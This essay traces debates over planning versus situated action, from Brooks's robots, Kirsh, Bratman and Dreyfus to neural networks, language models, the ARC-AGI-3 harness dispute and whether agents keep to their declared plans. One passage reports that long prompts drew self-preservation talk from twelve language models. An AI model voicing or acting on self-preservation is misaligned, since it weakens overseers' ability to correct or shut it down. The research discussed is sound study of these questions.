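A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks explained that its parts did not send each other reports of their actions. One part drove the robot until it faced a can. The arm began to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something interrupted a beam of infrared light between its fingers. Somebody could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would take the can away as if it had found it. Herbert did not store a plan of approaching, reaching and grasping, though an observer might describe its behaviour that way. Its designers had arranged the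 triggers so that each action produced the conditions for the next.

Brooks thought language and reasoning could come later, after sensing and movement. He inferred that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence because evolution took billions of years to produce animals that do both, and comparatively little time after that to produce language and reasoning. Later events support his view of what is hard, since computers now do advanced mathematics while robots still handle household objects worse than a child does. They don't support the order he proposed, because computers did not have to master movement before they could do mathematics.

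Critics often thought Brooks rejected all representation. He calls this criticism invalid in a passage quoted in a later history of his ideas, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*. He rejected explicit goals and the traditional model in which every object has its own symbol, but he allowed partial models of the world. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni objected to a different part of Brooks's programme, arguing that researchers could study complete agents in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments cost much less. Most language-model agents now work in such environments.

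### Kirsh's reply

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) replied to the claim that people carry out 97 per cent of their activity without concepts. Nobody had measured this figure, and Kirsh treated it as a challenge. He defined a concept as an ability to recognize what different things have in common and combine that shared feature with other ideas. Somebody with the concept "red" can think of red apples and red paint, and imagine a white door painted red.

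Kirsh first described the kind of task that suits Brooks's approach, using a jigsaw puzzle as an example. A piece either fits a gap or does not, and placing it correctly never prevents the player from placing another one later, so the player has to look carefully but does not have to think ahead. Kirsh concluded that an agent can rely on what it currently perceives if there are enough cues nearby and no action has irreversible bad effects later.

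Many ordinary tasks do not meet these conditions. They require knowledge that nothing in view at the time supplies. A person making tea for guests must work out how many cups to bring, and somebody loading the tray needs to know what else must fit on it. A person who hears that a friend has broken both legs expects to see crutches, and can recognize the friend from a distance despite their changed appearance.

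Kirsh also doubted that a robot like Herbert could transfer its skills. If it finds drink cans by looking for a red streak, it has learned nothing about coffee cups. A robot that represents both as graspable containers could use the same skill for each. A robot that falls back on simpler behaviour when something goes wrong also has no way to find the cause, whereas a radio repairer who has tried the usual fixes can reason about how the radio works.

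These examples make a good case for memory and concepts but a weaker one for planning. Kirsh himself pointed out that people use concepts when they take advice or remember a similar case, without necessarily making a plan. Several of his arguments also rest on the difficulty of seeing how a robot without concepts could do something, but engineers sometimes find a way to build one that can.

Kirsh asked how a robot could retrace its steps if it could not recognize the same place from another direction. Maja Mataric, a student of Brooks, built a robot called Toto that followed walls and recorded landmarks, such as a corridor running north. It stored each landmark in a small unit linked to its neighbours. When someone chose a landmark as the destination, its unit sent a signal through the network, and each unit used the signal to determine which way the robot should go. Toto needed a map, as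 Kirsh would have expected, but it had no separate planner to read it.

Commercial robot vacuum cleaners show that a robot can clean a floor by responding to its immediate surroundings, but that a map helps it do so efficiently. Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, and wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that one of his companies had put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Early Roombas had no map. They moved in spirals, followed walls and changed direction when they hit something. This worked because a missed patch of floor does no lasting harm and the robot will probably cross it later. In 2015 iRobot introduced a model that mapped the home with a camera, so that it could clean in rows and resume where it had left off after recharging.

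### Robots that learn from video

Many of Brooks's present opponents train vision-language-action models rather than writing planners by hand. In these models, a single neural network receives camera images and an instruction in words and produces the robot's movements. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) calls these models overhyped. He made his fullest case against current training methods in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025.

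His first objection is that the training data leave out touch. Tesla and another robot company, Figure, announced that they would train humanlike robots on videos of people using their hands. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video does not record what they detect. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles and takes about four times as long.

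The films show that one person's skill depended on touch, but not that a machine has to learn the skill the same way, since she had learned it with feeling in her fingers and then lost that feeling. Brooks gives a stronger example in his reply to a reader. People can put a hand into a bag, recognize several objects they cannot see and pull out the right one, using information that no ordinary camera outside the bag could provide.

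Brooks also has to explain why training on large amounts of data worked so well elsewhere. He admits that language models became fluent without the physical experience that most researchers, including him, had expected them to need. He argues that the training worked because engineers prepared the data with techniques for recording and transmitting speech, pictures or writing that people could understand. Nobody has developed comparable techniques for touch. This is a good reason to expect slower progress, but it does not show how much touch data a robot would need.

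His second objection is more surprising, given *Intelligence Without Representation*. Companies train a policy that maps the current sensor readings to the next movement, but Brooks thinks that people handling objects sometimes follow a "dexterity plan" and adjust how they carry it out according to what they feel. He tentatively suggests that such a plan might be a finite state machine, the device from which he built his layers. He now thinks that a robot should learn how to plan as well as how to react, though he has not returned to STRIPS. His objection applies to this way of training robots and not to every policy, since a policy can also take earlier readings into account.

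Some builders of robots that use learned control have also reintroduced a form of planning. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had not been trained. The model first produces a short phrase naming the next subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements to carry it out. The cleaning result is evidence that learned skills can transfer to new rooms, but it does not refute Brooks's claim about dexterity, because the robots had simple two-fingered grippers.

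Brooks thinks current training treats robots like characters in a video game and leaves out the forces and inertia of their bodies. He explains this using a distinction he drew in 1991 between situated and embodied robots. A situated robot responds to the world as it finds it, and an embodied robot has a body whose actions immediately affect what it senses. A robot that is thrown into the air and moves its limbs to stop itself spinning is embodied but not situated. A talking robot face that responds to people is situated but hardly embodied, because it does not physically interact with anything.

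In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that no laboratory had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He dismissed many company videos as "humanoid theater" filmed on tidy sets. Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes for investment with makers of humanoid robots. But he publishes predictions with dates and checks them every year. One is that robots in actual use will remain far less dexterous than people beyond 2036.

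### The size of a complete policy

An agent that never plans needs another way to choose its actions. Marcel Schoppers had proposed working out the right action for each situation beforehand and storing the results in what he called a universal plan, which is a policy in the decision-theoretic sense. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that the size of such a plan generally grows exponentially with the complexity of the task.

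A robot with 20 yes-or-no sensors has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of readings. If the robot has only two possible actions, a table listing the action for every combination needs one bit per entry and fits into 128 kilobytes. But each extra sensor doubles the table's size. With 40 sensors it has about 1.1 trillion entries, and with 300 it has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

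Some policies can be written much more briefly than as a full table. "Stop if the first sensor is on, otherwise go" covers all the million situations in a single line. But most policies have no such short description, because there are 2^1,048,576 ways to fill in the table for 20 sensors and far fewer short descriptions. Fewer than one policy in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the full table. Ginsberg concluded that an agent must look and then think before it acts.

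*Towards Efficient Universal* (2000) explains that Schoppers's defence relied largely on planning problems having structure. The policies people need may be among the rare ones with short descriptions. Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström made the limits more precise in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. They proved that, unless a widely accepted conjecture about computation is false, a universal plan cannot be at once compact, quick to consult and able to solve every solvable planning problem. A designer can use a huge table if size is unlimited, or have the agent make a new plan at every step if time is unlimited.

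Chapman replied to Ginsberg with a program called Blockhead. Ginsberg had used the "fruitcake problem", stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", as an example of a task too large for a universal plan. Nine blocks can be arranged in towers on a table in 4,596,553 ways. Blockhead solved the problem efficiently with a visual system and a fixed network like Pengi's.

An agent can build the tower without a table of 4.6 million entries by following a simple strategy. It finds the block with the next letter the tower needs. If other blocks are on top of that block, the agent moves the uppermost one to the table. Otherwise, it puts the block it found on the tower. The agent only has to know about the tower and the block it is looking for, so most differences between arrangements do not matter.

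Blockhead refutes the claim that a program of this type must store an answer for every arrangement. Whether it also refutes "look, think, leap" is less clear, because the program computes while it acts when it searches for the right block. Chapman had also found the structure of the problem himself before he built the network.

Go later provided a test of both sides. It has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no table could cover them. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that their trained network, choosing moves without looking ahead, reached a rating of 3,055, close to that of the program that had beaten the European champion two years earlier. When the program used the same network to search through possible continuations, its rating rose to 5,185. A compact policy can therefore play very well in a game with so many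 positions, as Schoppers and Chapman would have hoped, but looking ahead made the program much stronger.

### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman defended plans without supposing that they work like programs. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he started from the fact that people have little time to think and the world changes while they think. Someone who constantly reconsidered every option would often act too late. People also need to coordinate what they do today with what they and others will do tomorrow. They can act in time and coordinate by settling some questions in advance and reopening them only for a good reason.

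Suppose somebody decides on Monday to take the train to a conference on Friday. The decision is only a partial plan, because they still have to work out how to get to the station. But they can already rule out lunch at home on Friday without comparing it with the conference. They would have a reason to reconsider the plan if there were a rail strike.

Ten decisions with three options each give 59,049 combinations. Someone who settles the decisions one at a time looks at only 30 options, but may miss a better combination. Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this idea into a design for a program in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). A filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, and an override lets the program reconsider a plan when something important enough happens.

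This gave Pollack an answer to Agre and Chapman. In *What Are Plans For?* (1990), they had contrasted plans that work like computer programs with plans that work like directions from a friend, which the traveller has to interpret. Pollack argued in *The Uses of Plans* (1992) that plans also guide an agent's thinking. The agent uses them to decide which problems to work on and which options to ignore, and they can make a new goal easier to achieve. For example, a traveller who is already going to the station can buy stamps there without comparing all the post offices in town.

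Agre's claim that people continually decide afresh, with little effort, conflicts with this account, because commitment saves almost no effort if reconsidering takes almost none. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested the trade-off between commitment and reconsideration in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). Their simulated agents scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared on a grid. "Bold" agents finished each plan before making another, and "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. When thinking took time, bold agents did better in a slowly changing world and cautious agents did better in a rapidly changing one. The right amount of commitment therefore depends on how long thinking takes and how fast the world changes, and a grid game cannot measure either for everyday life.

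A field experiment gives some idea of how much a plan can affect what people do. In *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates* (2011), Katherine Milkman, John Beshears and colleagues studied letters telling a company's employees when they could get a free flu vaccination. Some letters also invited the employee to write down a date and time. About 37 per cent of the employees who received this prompt got vaccinated, compared with 33 per cent of those who received only the information. The prompt had a measurable effect, but most people did what they would have done without it. This fits Bratman's view, and also Suchman's view that plans are resources.

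### The argument about symbols

In *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation*, published in *Cognitive Science* in 1993, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon tried to bring the dispute back within conventional cognitive science. They argued that people and robots that respond quickly to their surroundings are still using symbols, by which they meant patterns that stand for something. Pengi's network received a signal about "the bee I am attacking", and they argued that Pengi was a symbolic program because this signal stood for a bee. They said the same of Brooks's robots, and doubted that either design could be extended to complex tasks unless its builders made more use of symbols. Several of the people they criticized replied in the same issue.

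In *Situativity and Symbols*, James Greeno and Joyce Moore proposed a narrower definition, under which a pattern is a symbol only if somebody interprets it as standing for something. So a road sign warning of a bend is a symbol for a driver who reads it. The driver can then steer round the bend by responding to the road itself, and whether the steering also involves symbols is a question for research.

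William Clancey made a related objection from neuroscience. He accused Vera and Simon of assuming that the brain processes behind writing, reading and discussing symbols must themselves consist of symbols. Agre complained in *The Symbolic Worldview* that Vera and Simon translated every alternative into their own vocabulary, and so missed his interest in how agents and their surroundings interact. Suchman replied that she had never denied that people use plans and symbols. She wanted to know how people use them in practice, which is a different question from how the mind works.

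Much of this argument was about what words meant. Both sides agreed on what Pengi's network did when a bee came into line with an ice cube. Its signals are symbols on Vera and Simon's definition but not on Kirsh's, because Kirsh required that an agent be able to combine symbols into new expressions. Observing Pengi further could not show which definition is correct. Vera and Simon's definition is also so broad that the bending metal strip in a thermostat would seem to qualify, since it stands for the temperature. On that definition, their claim that situated agents use symbols is almost certainly true but explains little about how those agents work. Agre had complained of similar trouble with the word "plan".

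Some of the disagreement was about facts. If two people face the same copier and only one decided that morning to make double-sided copies, the decision can affect what that person does only through something they remember. Experiments like the one with the vaccination letters can measure such effects. Researchers can also test Kirsh's claim by giving people or robots a task that requires combining familiar ideas in a new way. Vera and Simon's doubt about complex tasks was a prediction about engineering that later systems could confirm or refute.

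## Whether neural networks and language models answered Dreyfus

Dreyfus originally criticized programs that follow hand-written rules. Neural networks learn from examples, so their success could confirm his claims about rules or refute his claims about computers. He revised his criticism to address neural networks, and later to address researchers who had tried to build AI on Heidegger's ideas. Since his death in 2017, others have applied it to language models.

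### The return of the perceptron

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus described the history of AI as a contest between two programmes. Newell and Simon wanted computers to manipulate symbols, while Frank Rosenblatt wanted them to simulate nerve cells. He thought it would be easier to build a system that learns, and then study it, than to specify intelligent behaviour beforehand. In the late 1950s his perceptron learned to sort simple patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections.

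Research on perceptrons nearly stopped after Minsky and Papert published a book in 1969 on what networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not do. Suppose a unit in such a network should switch on when exactly one of two lights is on. It adds up the weights of the lights that are on, w₁ and w₂, and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold t. It must stay off when both lights are off, so t can't be negative. It must switch on for either light alone, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t. But since t isn't negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, and the unit wrongly switches on when both lights are on. A network with an intermediate layer can solve this problem. Dreyfus and Dreyfus complained that the book had given readers the impression that extra layers would not help.

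Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus welcomed the revival of neural networks in the 1980s because it challenged an assumption they traced back to Plato, that understanding a subject means having a theory of it. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may learn how they typically behave without acquiring any theory of physics. If common sense is this kind of know-how, programmers had failed to write it down because there was no theory to write, but a network might still acquire it.

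### Generalizing in ways no person would

The same article contains the brothers' main doubts. A useful network must treat new examples like old ones of the same type, but somebody has to decide what counts as the same type. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the rule is n² − n + 2. Most people think of 16, but nothing in the three examples shows that a network that answered 14 would be wrong.

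Designers can prevent odd generalizations by restricting what a network can learn. But the Dreyfus brothers argued that the good sense then belongs to the designer and will not carry over to situations the designer did not foresee. They suggested that a network might generalize as people do only if it shared the brain's structure and had human needs, emotions and a body that can be injured.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What artificial experts can and cannot do*, illustrated the problem with a legend about an army that trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on the original photographs but failed on new ones. All the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Nobody has traced the story to an experiment. The brothers recommended training networks in the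 order people learn, from rules and facts towards responses to whole situations. Developers of language models later did almost the reverse, training first on enormous amounts of ordinary text and then adding instructions on how to behave. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) again concluded that a learning machine would need to share human concerns to generalize as people do.

Better evidence for this doubt came much later. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, but a network misclassified them, for example classifying a dog as a cat. They labelled each altered photograph with the network's mistake and trained a new network only on these photographs. The new network recognized cats in unaltered photographs far more often than chance, because it had learned real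 regularities that people do not notice. This is close to what the brothers had described, but it does not show that a body would have kept the network from learning those regularities.

### Dreyfus on his own followers

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian* (2007), Dreyfus criticized researchers who had rejected the planning model. He thought Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. He objected that Agre and Chapman had decided in advance which objects mattered in Pengi and how the program should respond to them, so it learned nothing.

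Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on rabbits' sense of smell. On Freeman's account, when a hungry rabbit sniffs and then finds a carrot, its success strengthens the connections between the nerve cells that were active. Later, the smell of carrot produces a characteristic pattern of activity across the whole region of the brain that handles smells. The pattern depends on what the smell has meant to the rabbit, and it changes when the rabbit learns other smells. Dreyfus thought this showed how an animal could respond directly to what is significant, without storing a symbol for "carrot" and then working out whether carrots matter.

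Dreyfus nevertheless doubted that anybody could use Freeman's model to build humanlike intelligence. He thought the machine would need a detailed model of a body like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. Freeman's experiments support the claim that a brain's response to a smell depends on past experience. They give less support to Dreyfus's claim about the body, because training also changes the patterns of activity in an artificial network that has no needs.

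### Learned patterns instead of rules

Those who think Dreyfus won can point out that engineers spent decades trying to write rules for recognizing objects and understanding sentences, then made rapid progress once they let networks learn from examples. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, cites Crevier's judgement that time had proved some of Dreyfus's comments accurate and perceptive. By 2007 Dreyfus was saying that he had won and his opponents had given up.

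But Dreyfus had not predicted that neural networks would succeed. In 1988 he and his brother wrote that the networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail". They noted that networks had trouble with problems that require many steps, and compared the confidence of the networks' builders to that of symbolic researchers in the 1960s. The builders turned out to be right. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that its model of that name solved 98 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

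Later research also complicates the brothers' view of what networks learn. In 1988 they observed that most of the units in a network trained on family relationships did not correspond to anything people have a word for. Teaching the network one more fact could also change what some units detected, so they argued that these units did not amount to a theory of families. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a method that looks for patterns spread over many units. They reported millions of such patterns in a language model, many of them easy to name. One was active when text or an image concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge constantly. The brothers were right about single units, but networks can contain recognizable features that nobody programmed. Whether these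 features add up to a theory of anything is still an open question.

### Fluency without a body

On the opposite view, machines without bodies now do what Dreyfus thought required a body. Even Brooks admits that language models became fluent without physical experience. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), arguing that the best language models were already general because they could deal with almost any topic in many languages and follow instructions for tasks they had not been trained on. They were not replying to Dreyfus in particular, but if they are right, a system can learn to handle an enormous range of situations without needs or a body.

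One well-known test comes from an example of Winograd's. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 that a machine would need common sense to work out the pronoun in many such sentences. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues reported that language models trained further on such problems were scoring above 90 per cent by 2019, but concluded that the test did not require the common sense Levesque had in mind. Dreyfus's defenders could say the same about any test after a machine passes it, so they need to say beforehand which tests would change their minds.

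Daniel Dennett, a philosopher and longtime opponent of Dreyfus, made a similar complaint the day after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Appearing with Dreyfus on television, he suggested that it was time for the sceptics to start moving the goalposts. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, checked what Dreyfus had said about chess. He had reported that one program lost to a ten-year-old in 1960, and journalists turned this into a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. But Dreyfus had classed chess among the "uncomputable games", and Martin and Williams show why he was too confident.

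On their reading, Dreyfus considered three ways a computer might play a game well. It could examine every continuation, use a mathematical short cut, or use experts' rules of thumb to limit the search. Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of matches from one row and whoever takes the last match wins, has a short cut. Suppose the rows contain 3, 4 and 5 matches, or 011, 100 and 101 in binary. A player wins by always leaving an even number of ones in every column. Only the middle column has an odd number, so the right move is to take two matches from the row of three, which leaves 001, 100 and 101. Chess has too many continuations to examine and no known short cut, and Dreyfus believed that experts could never put what they know into rules.

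Deep Blue's programmers also stored 700,000 grandmaster games, and the program gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often made successfully in the same position. The program could thus use the grandmasters' skill even though nobody had expressed it in rules. Martin and Williams similarly see language models as machines that draw on the human skill recorded in text. If so, Dreyfus could be right that experts cannot state what they know but wrong to infer that a computer cannot use it.

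This is a better objection than Deep Blue's victory alone, although the stored games only supplemented the program's enormous search. The comparison with language models is also limited, because Deep Blue looked up positions that had already occurred, while a language model can respond to a sentence nobody has written before. Machines also don't always have to rely on human skill, since DeepMind's 2017 Go program learned entirely from games against itself.

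### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Dreyfus's defenders could still argue that language models do well only where people have left plenty of examples. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark relevant to this argument. It puts a system into a series of small games shown on a grid, without telling it the rules or the goal. The system has to try actions, see what changes and work out the goal. The games require no language or knowledge of a particular culture. The score depends partly on how many actions the system needs compared with people, so a low score can reflect slow progress as well as failure.

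People can solve all the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading AI model at the time of release was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July the foundation measured 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In September it published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what record of earlier moves it can consult. The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from its Provider Adapter harness, which includes features OpenAI designed to manage what information is available to the model during a long game. OpenAI uses the higher score to say that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. *OpenAI's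 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), an article in The Next Web, objects to this.

The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. The higher score also bears on Dreyfus's question, because a model together with its harness is still a machine without needs or a body. The higher score would be weaker evidence if the harness contained knowledge of the games, since the good sense would then come from the designers. Either score makes it hard to maintain that only a creature with bodily needs can discover what matters in an unfamiliar task.

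However, the games are not the kind of situation that Dreyfus considered most difficult. In 1988 he and his brother distinguished a universe, a set of related facts, from a world, such as business or the theatre, which also includes people's purposes, skills and practices. The ARC-AGI-3 games are universes because the program contains everything that can affect the result, whereas a quarrel between a jockey and a horse's owner could affect a real race. The scores therefore count against Dreyfus's claim about bodies more than against his claim about the shared background of everyday life.

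### Relevance without care

A third group of writers accept that the machines work but think that Dreyfus's criticism now applies to something else. Language models use a design called the transformer, whose central operation, attention, determines how much each word in a text should affect the processing of another. The model calculates a score s for each word and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

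weight of word i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

If there are only two words, with scores of 2 and 1, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. Training determines how the model calculates the scores, so nobody has to write a rule for what is relevant. This resembles the "zeroing in" that Dreyfus thought programs could not do.

Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, grants that engineers have solved this problem, but argues that a model calculates relevance without caring about anything. Heidegger used "care" for the way people's own lives are at stake in what they do, partly because they know they will die. A medical system that saves money by denying treatment to expensive patients has done what its objective required. Shakeri argues that such a system, unlike a person, cannot ask whether it should be pursuing that objective. A manager who schedules her staff with an algorithm, for example,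 can feel that something is wrong even though she is using it correctly. Shakeri concludes that people must make any decision with serious and irreversible consequences, because only they can suffer from being wrong.

Brains may also work by minimizing errors in their predictions, which would make a zebra an optimizer too. Shakeri replies that a zebra reduces its errors in the course of staying alive, while an AI system has nothing at stake beyond its loss, the number that measures its errors during training. Here Shakeri treats training as the model's life, but a trained language model in ordinary use is no longer reducing its loss. Training shaped it, somewhat as natural selection shaped the zebra. That still doesn't give the model anything to lose, but Shakeri needs to show this directly.

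Shakeri's claim that AI systems cannot question their objectives is also ambiguous. A language model can object to a plan for denying people treatment, and researchers can measure how often it does. If Shakeri means that such objections involve no real concern, these measurements do not test the claim. Shakeri describes the argument as an account of what kind of thing a model is, not as an alternative to technical explanations of its failures.

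Schuering and Schmid make a similar shift in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), where they conclude that AI has "not completely disproven" Dreyfus. They say that a system can display ethical reasoning, as when a self-driving car hits a pole instead of a person, but is not really reasoning ethically. The first claim is about performance, and better driving could change it without affecting the second, which is about understanding.

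Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that language models produce fluent falsehoods, known as hallucinations, because they relate words only to other words, without the sense of time, mood and concern that people bring to language. For example, a model asked how Galileo influenced Aristotle might describe the influence instead of rejecting the question, even though Aristotle died almost 1,900 years before Galileo was born. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that the best current models are less likely to make this mistake, but expect similar ones to reappear on harder questions.

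Not all their examples are good tests. They expect models to guess inconsistently at what "it" means in "The candle melted the plastic cup because it was too close." But if the candle is too close to the cup, the cup is also too close to the candle, so people might also hesitate.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also argue that a transformer cannot decline to answer because it always has to produce another word. But the next words can be "I don't know". Adam Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination differently in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that guesses scores better. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would improve the expected score only when the model had more than a 75 per cent chance of being right. Researchers can compare the two explanations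 by training models with this penalty. If hallucinations become rare even on the difficult questions Ackermann and Emanuilov have in mind, their account loses its main evidence.

### Evidence about what matters to a system

One version of the claim about care can be tested experimentally. If a machine must have humanlike needs to generalize as people do, then giving learning robots such needs should make them generalize more like people, while training similar machines without them on more data should not. If machines without such needs did generalize as people do, that would count against this version, particularly in everyday situations where much of what matters is unstated.

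Evidence that something matters to the system itself is harder to find. Ackermann and Emanuilov tested twelve language models and found that long prompts could bring out talk of self-preservation, which they regard as simulated. People have written a great deal about wanting to survive, so a model can produce such talk by imitation.

Choices in which the system gives something up are slightly better evidence. In *Can LLMs Make Trade-Offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?* (2024), Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues told language models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, but said that the highest-scoring option would also cause them pain. Several models usually chose that option when the stated pain was mild and switched to another when it passed a certain level. But the pain existed only in the instructions, and the models had learned from text in which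 people avoid pain.

Freeman's rabbits suggest what stronger evidence might look like. What happened to a rabbit after it sniffed changed how it responded to smells later, and the rabbit needed the food to stay alive. Most language models do not learn from the consequences of their answers during use, and a wrong answer does not affect their ability to keep running. A machine would be a much better candidate if it had to maintain itself, learned from its own successes and failures, and protected what it needed without being told to. Someone who follows Shakeri could still say that such a machine only calculates, but would then have to explain why the same description does not apply to the rabbit.

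## Whether language-model agents execute their plans

The users of Suchman's copier never saw the plan they were supposed to follow. Language-model agents often write their plans in ordinary language, and the software that runs them records every action. Researchers can therefore study Suchman's question in these agents: whether a written plan determines what the agent does, is something it consults along the way, or mainly helps it account for its actions afterwards.

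### One bug fix

In a programming agent, the model writes some reasoning and a command, such as one that opens a file or runs a test. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text the model uses to write its next reasoning and command. This continues until the model submits its work.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the model DeepSeek-R1 fixed a bug using the SWE-agent harness. The harness's standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch.

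| Steps | What the agent did | What the plan settled | What the situation settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the file with the bug | Look at the code first | Which file to open |
| 2–3 | Wrote a test that reproduced the bug, and ran it | Reproduce the bug before editing | What the test should check |
| 4 | Edited the file | Patch the code next | What to change |
| 5–7 | Wrote and ran a broader test | Validate the patch | Which further cases to try |
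| 8 | Edited the file again | Nothing | Unusual cases still needed handling |
| 9 | Ran the test again, then submitted | Validate the patch | Whether the result was good enough to stop |

The plan determined the order of the phases but little else, and nearly everything else depended on the code and the test results. In step 8 the agent returned to a phase it had already completed.

SWE-agent's designers wrote this plan, but other agents write their own. Some harnesses include a to-do list, which the model fills in and updates as it works. Either way, nothing normally forces the model to follow the plan.

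### Writing a plan that works

Researchers have also tested whether language models can produce valid plans. In PlanBench, a set of tests by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, a model reads a description of a world of blocks, including the preconditions and effects of each action, and writes a complete plan. A program then checks every step. GPT-4 solved about 35 per cent of 600 problems. In 2024 the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview, which was built to reason at length before answering, solved 98 per cent.

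The group also replaced the names of the actions with misleading ones, such as "attack" and "feast". This does not affect a planner like STRIPS, but it reduced o1-preview's score to 53 per cent. Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp reported in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that GPT-5 solved about as many problems from a planning competition as LAMA, an established planning program. Disguising the names still lowered the language models' scores, but by less than in earlier tests.

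GPT-4's low scores are therefore no longer good evidence that language models cannot plan. But these tests describe the world completely and accurately, so nothing unexpected can happen. Suchman accepted that people can make plans and asked what happens to a plan when somebody acts.

### Keeping to the plan

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three open models write plans and then act in an ordinary loop that did not enforce them. They counted a run as faithful if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between. Depending on the model, 22 to 27 per cent of runs were faithful on simulated household tasks and 12 to 25 per cent on software bugs. On two sets of website tasks, the ranges were 28 to 45 per cent and 42 to 68 per cent.

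Agents kept to longer plans less often, partly because each added step is another chance to deviate. An agent that keeps to each step with a probability of 0.85 will keep to all of a five-step plan 44 per cent of the time and all of a ten-step plan 20 per cent of the time. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 37 per cent of plans with four or five steps and 21 per cent of those with six or seven, about what a constant rate per step would give. Gemma-4-26B dropped from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, so something besides the number of steps must have made its longer plans harder to keep to.

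These percentages also depend on what counts as carrying out a step. When two people judged 100 of the household runs by hand, their agreement scored only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic check agreed with each of them about equally well. Suchman's copier users had similar trouble deciding whether they had closed the "document cover".

Oota and colleagues then wrote programs that enforce a plan. The simplest follows the plan from start to finish without revising it, rather like Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents. On the household tasks, it raised Gemma's success rate from 15 to 52 per cent and DeepSeek's from 48 to 56, but on one set of website tasks DeepSeek's rate fell from 47 to 37 per cent. DeepSeek's best result on the household tasks, 92 per cent, came from a program that tried several plans and kept the most promising run. Some of that gain came from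 the extra attempts, since a program that divides the task into subgoals reached 96 per cent when allowed three retries.

Agents left to themselves often depart from their plans, and some would do better if they followed them, which partly supports the case for planning. But how much a plan should control depends on the task, and a plan that looks good can still fail. On the household tasks, a language model's ratings of the plans had almost no correlation with whether the agent succeeded (at most 0.18).

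### Consulting the plan

A plan can affect an agent even if the agent does not follow it closely. To measure this effect, researchers need to compare runs with and without the plan, as Milkman and colleagues did with their vaccination letters. Liu and colleagues made this comparison in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, using four models and eight versions of the instructions.

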